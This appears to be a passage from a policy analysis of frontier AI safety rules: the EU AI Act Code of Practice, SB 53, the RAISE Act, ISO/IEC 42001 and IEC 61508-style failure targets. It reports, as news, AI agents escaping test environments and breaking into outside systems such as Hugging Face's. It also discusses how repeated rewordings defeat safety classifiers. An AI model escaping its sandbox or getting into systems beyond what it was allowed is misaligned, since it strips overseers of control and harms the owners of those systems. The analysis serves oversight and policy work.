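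The developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for these models. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why it accepts the risk and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities. A developer therefore can't present a model's refusals as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

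The report must describe every version of the model on the market or in use, including differences in their safeguards. That would cover a version without classifiers on a contractors' platform. But Anthropic believed its classifiers were on, so it would probably have given the AI Office a wrong description in good faith. The Code does not explicitly require a completeness check that would have revealed the mistake.

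The Code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. A developer may skip this if the model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or if the developer searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. Evaluators must have no financial dependence on the developer, but the Code doesn't specify when ordinary fees become dependence. That matters for firms such as Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly.

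The Code's main weakness is that the developer decides what counts as acceptable. If it sets a weak requirement, it can easily meet it, which is also true of the UK AI Security Institute's five steps. The developer can describe its estimate of a risk with just a word, such as "moderate". It can also change its tiers, much as Anthropic rewrote its capability thresholds, but must record the reasons and show the AI Office the new version within five business days.

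The AI Office can reject a poor justification only if it has people who can recognise one. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, so a unit of that size could examine each company's reports closely.

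### California and New York

SB 53 relies much more on publication. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers must disclose how they govern and reduce risk, and report certain safety incidents. The strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it applies safeguards and uses outsiders to assess whether they work.

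A company can meet that requirement by describing its approach, since the law sets no minimum strength for a safeguard. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". But a large developer must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company writes that its classifier checks every answer, running one platform without the classifier for eleven months could break the law. If it writes that it uses classifiers where appropriate, a violation would be much harder to prove. The law therefore makes companies' commitments more reliable, but it also gives them a reason to commit to less.

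Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks good practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. The compliance framework is therefore the place to start when checking which of Anthropic's promises California could enforce.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to ease a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Under SB 53, companies with the technical expertise design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while the state gains some power to check their claims. This is a reasonable way to learn about poorly understood risks, but it leaves California without a standard for saying that a safeguard is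 too weak.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 also did not apply to an incident it might have been expected to cover, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the EU Code, a developer must report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

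New York came closer to limiting residual risk. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a comparable ban, in 2024. Opponents of such bans can fairly argue that developers can't easily tell from the word "unreasonable" what evidence would be enough. But without any limit, a developer could openly report that a safeguard is weak and release the model anyway.

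New York's law requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California's allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### What was in force by December 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The White House Accord and the EU Code are both voluntary. The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Act behind the Code is binding, and a company that does not follow the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

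The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

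The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into outside systems. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Its first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. None of these requests is a finding that a company broke the law.

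Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Signatories to the Code promise to manage risks during development as well as after release, but that promise is voluntary and can't change what the Act covers. If the exemption applies, the regulator could have detailed evidence about the safeguards on a public product but little power over a test environment where the same model runs without them.

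### What the companies require of themselves

Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons have a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It makes a narrower promise about its own classifiers, that they will be at least as robust as its first ones.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases a model that reaches the "High" capability level. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

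Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) relies on a safety case. If a model reaches a critical capability level, a company governance body must find that the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level.

Reviewers can interpret "significantly", "sufficiently" and "acceptable" differently and reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In the invented example from the section on risk estimates, the guarded model raised an attacker's average chance of success from 0.13% to 0.26%. One reviewer might approve the release because the safeguards removed 91% of the uplift. Another might reject it because attackers became twice as likely to succeed, which in that example meant 2,600 expected deaths a year. A company could reduce this disagreement by stating in advance how many percentage points or expected deaths it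 would accept. The estimate would still be uncertain, but reviewers would judge it against the same limit.

Not every developer has such a policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compared eight developers with the EU Code, listed policies for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

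ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to manage AI. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, assesses their risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects problems. An outside certifier then checks whether it meets these requirements.

The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard contains no maximum jailbreak rate and no minimum number of hours that a safeguard must withstand attack. A certifier might confirm that a company has a procedure for testing classifiers and followed it in the cases the certifier sampled. The company could meet the standard even if its classifiers failed most of the tests, provided it recorded the failures and dealt with them under its procedure.

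Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025 and still listed it in July 2026, even though the eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers fell between those dates. The standard doesn't require the certifier to confirm that a classifier runs on every route to the model, so the certifier may not have made a mistake.

### A numerical target for failure

IEC 61508 is a standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed, such as a system that shuts a valve when pressure rises. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates. For equipment needed no more than once a year, SIL 2 means that the average chance of a dangerous failure each time it is needed is at least 1 in 1,000 but less than 1 in 100.

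Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the tolerable risk. Suppose pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once every five years, and the owner will tolerate a rupture once in 1,000 years. The pressure will rise dangerously about 200 times in 1,000 years, so the shutdown system may fail only one of those times. That is a failure rate of 0.5%, which falls within SIL 2. Somebody still has to decide how many ruptures are tolerable, but engineers can then use the standard to convert that decision into a requirement they can check.

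AI developers could do the same calculation, but they would struggle to show that they had met the target. Engineers can measure how quickly valves wear out, but AI safeguards also face attackers who search for weaknesses. Suppose a classifier misses one in 1,000 randomly chosen ways of wording a harmful request. An attacker who tries 1,000 independent wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked, so the classifier's failure rate against that attacker may rise from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

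The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, but for mistakes in design and software it prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A jailbreak exploits a weakness in design, so a developer who called a classifier "SIL 2" because it blocked 99.5% of test prompts would be misapplying a target meant for random hardware faults.

The method works much better for accidental failures, such as a wrong setting that turns off a classifier without anyone noticing. If such failures happen at random times, each lasts on average for half the interval between checks. For rare failures, this gives a simple approximation:

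> share of time the safeguard is off ≈ failures per year × years between checks ÷ 2

For the table, suppose that a wrong setting turns off a classifier once every ten years on average, that each check covers every route to the model, and that staff fix the problem immediately.

| Time between checks | Average share of time the classifier is off |
|---|---|
| One year | 5% |
| One month | 0.4% |
| One week | 0.1% |

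The developer would have to check at least every ten weeks to keep the average below 1%. The developer could set that target without knowing anything about jailbreaks, and an auditor could verify the checks from records. Attack tests would still have to show what the classifier can withstand while it is running.

When developers estimate the combined reliability of several safeguards, they can also use the standard's treatment of shared causes of failure, such as a power cut that disables two shutdown systems at once.

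### Absolute and marginal risk

Even a precise limit does not specify what a developer should compare its model with. Anthropic's February report considers both marginal and absolute risk. It defines marginal risk as the risk Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the level of risk the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

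The choice can determine whether a safeguard is good enough. The guarded model described earlier raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.13% to 0.26%. Suppose that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to that chance, and that attackers use whichever available model helps them most and gain nothing from using two.

| Situation | Chance of success before release | Chance after release | Added risk (points) | Within the limit? |
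|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other model can help (the absolute comparison) | 0.13% | 0.26% | 0.13 | No |
| A rival already offers an equally capable model without safeguards | 1.52% | 1.52% | 0 | Yes |
| A rival already offers an identical guarded model | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0 | Yes |

The safeguard is the same in every row. Under the marginal test, it is sufficient whenever a rival's model is at least as useful to an attacker. In the second row, the developer could remove all its safeguards without adding any risk. The third row is more troubling because each of two developers can correctly say that its own model adds no risk while the other's is available, yet together they have doubled attackers' chance of success. Anthropic's absolute measure avoids this problem because it is based on what would happen if everyone made the same choice.

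The best argument for the marginal test is that a developer controls only its own models. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, blocking biology questions inconveniences legitimate scientists and prevents little harm. A strict company might also lose customers to a less careful one, which could increase the total risk. Meta's July 2025 policy reflected this reasoning in its test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

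But a developer that applies the test has to know how dangerous its rivals' models are, and it benefits from overestimating the danger. The outcome can also change without warning. If the rival in the second row withdrew its model, the guarded model would add 0.13 points and exceed the limit. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 was much easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5. If Grok were equally useful for the harm in question, Anthropic could cite that result as a reason to weaken its own, much better safeguards.

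OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions prevent a complete race to the bottom, but OpenAI's level of protection could still fall each time a rival releases a system with weak safeguards.

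The EU Code mostly avoids the problem when it allows comparisons. A developer may do less testing on a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", but only if it has no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's own risk is unacceptable, so a rival's dangerous model would not qualify. Models on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 are a weaker basis for comparison because they can serve as references without a full assessment. The Code also uses a marginal test for security. It exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is publicly available to download, even if the downloadable model is dangerous.

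An absolute limit is the better test of whether a safeguard is sufficient, because a competitor's bad behavior doesn't make the limit easier to meet. Marginal risk is still relevant to what one company should do when others exceed that limit. Anthropic argued in February that its continued work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because staying in business allows it to do other useful things. Even if that is true, it is a reason to accept the residual risk, not evidence that the risk is small. A company that relies on this argument should state the residual risk separately, so that people who doubt the benefits can still judge the safeguards.
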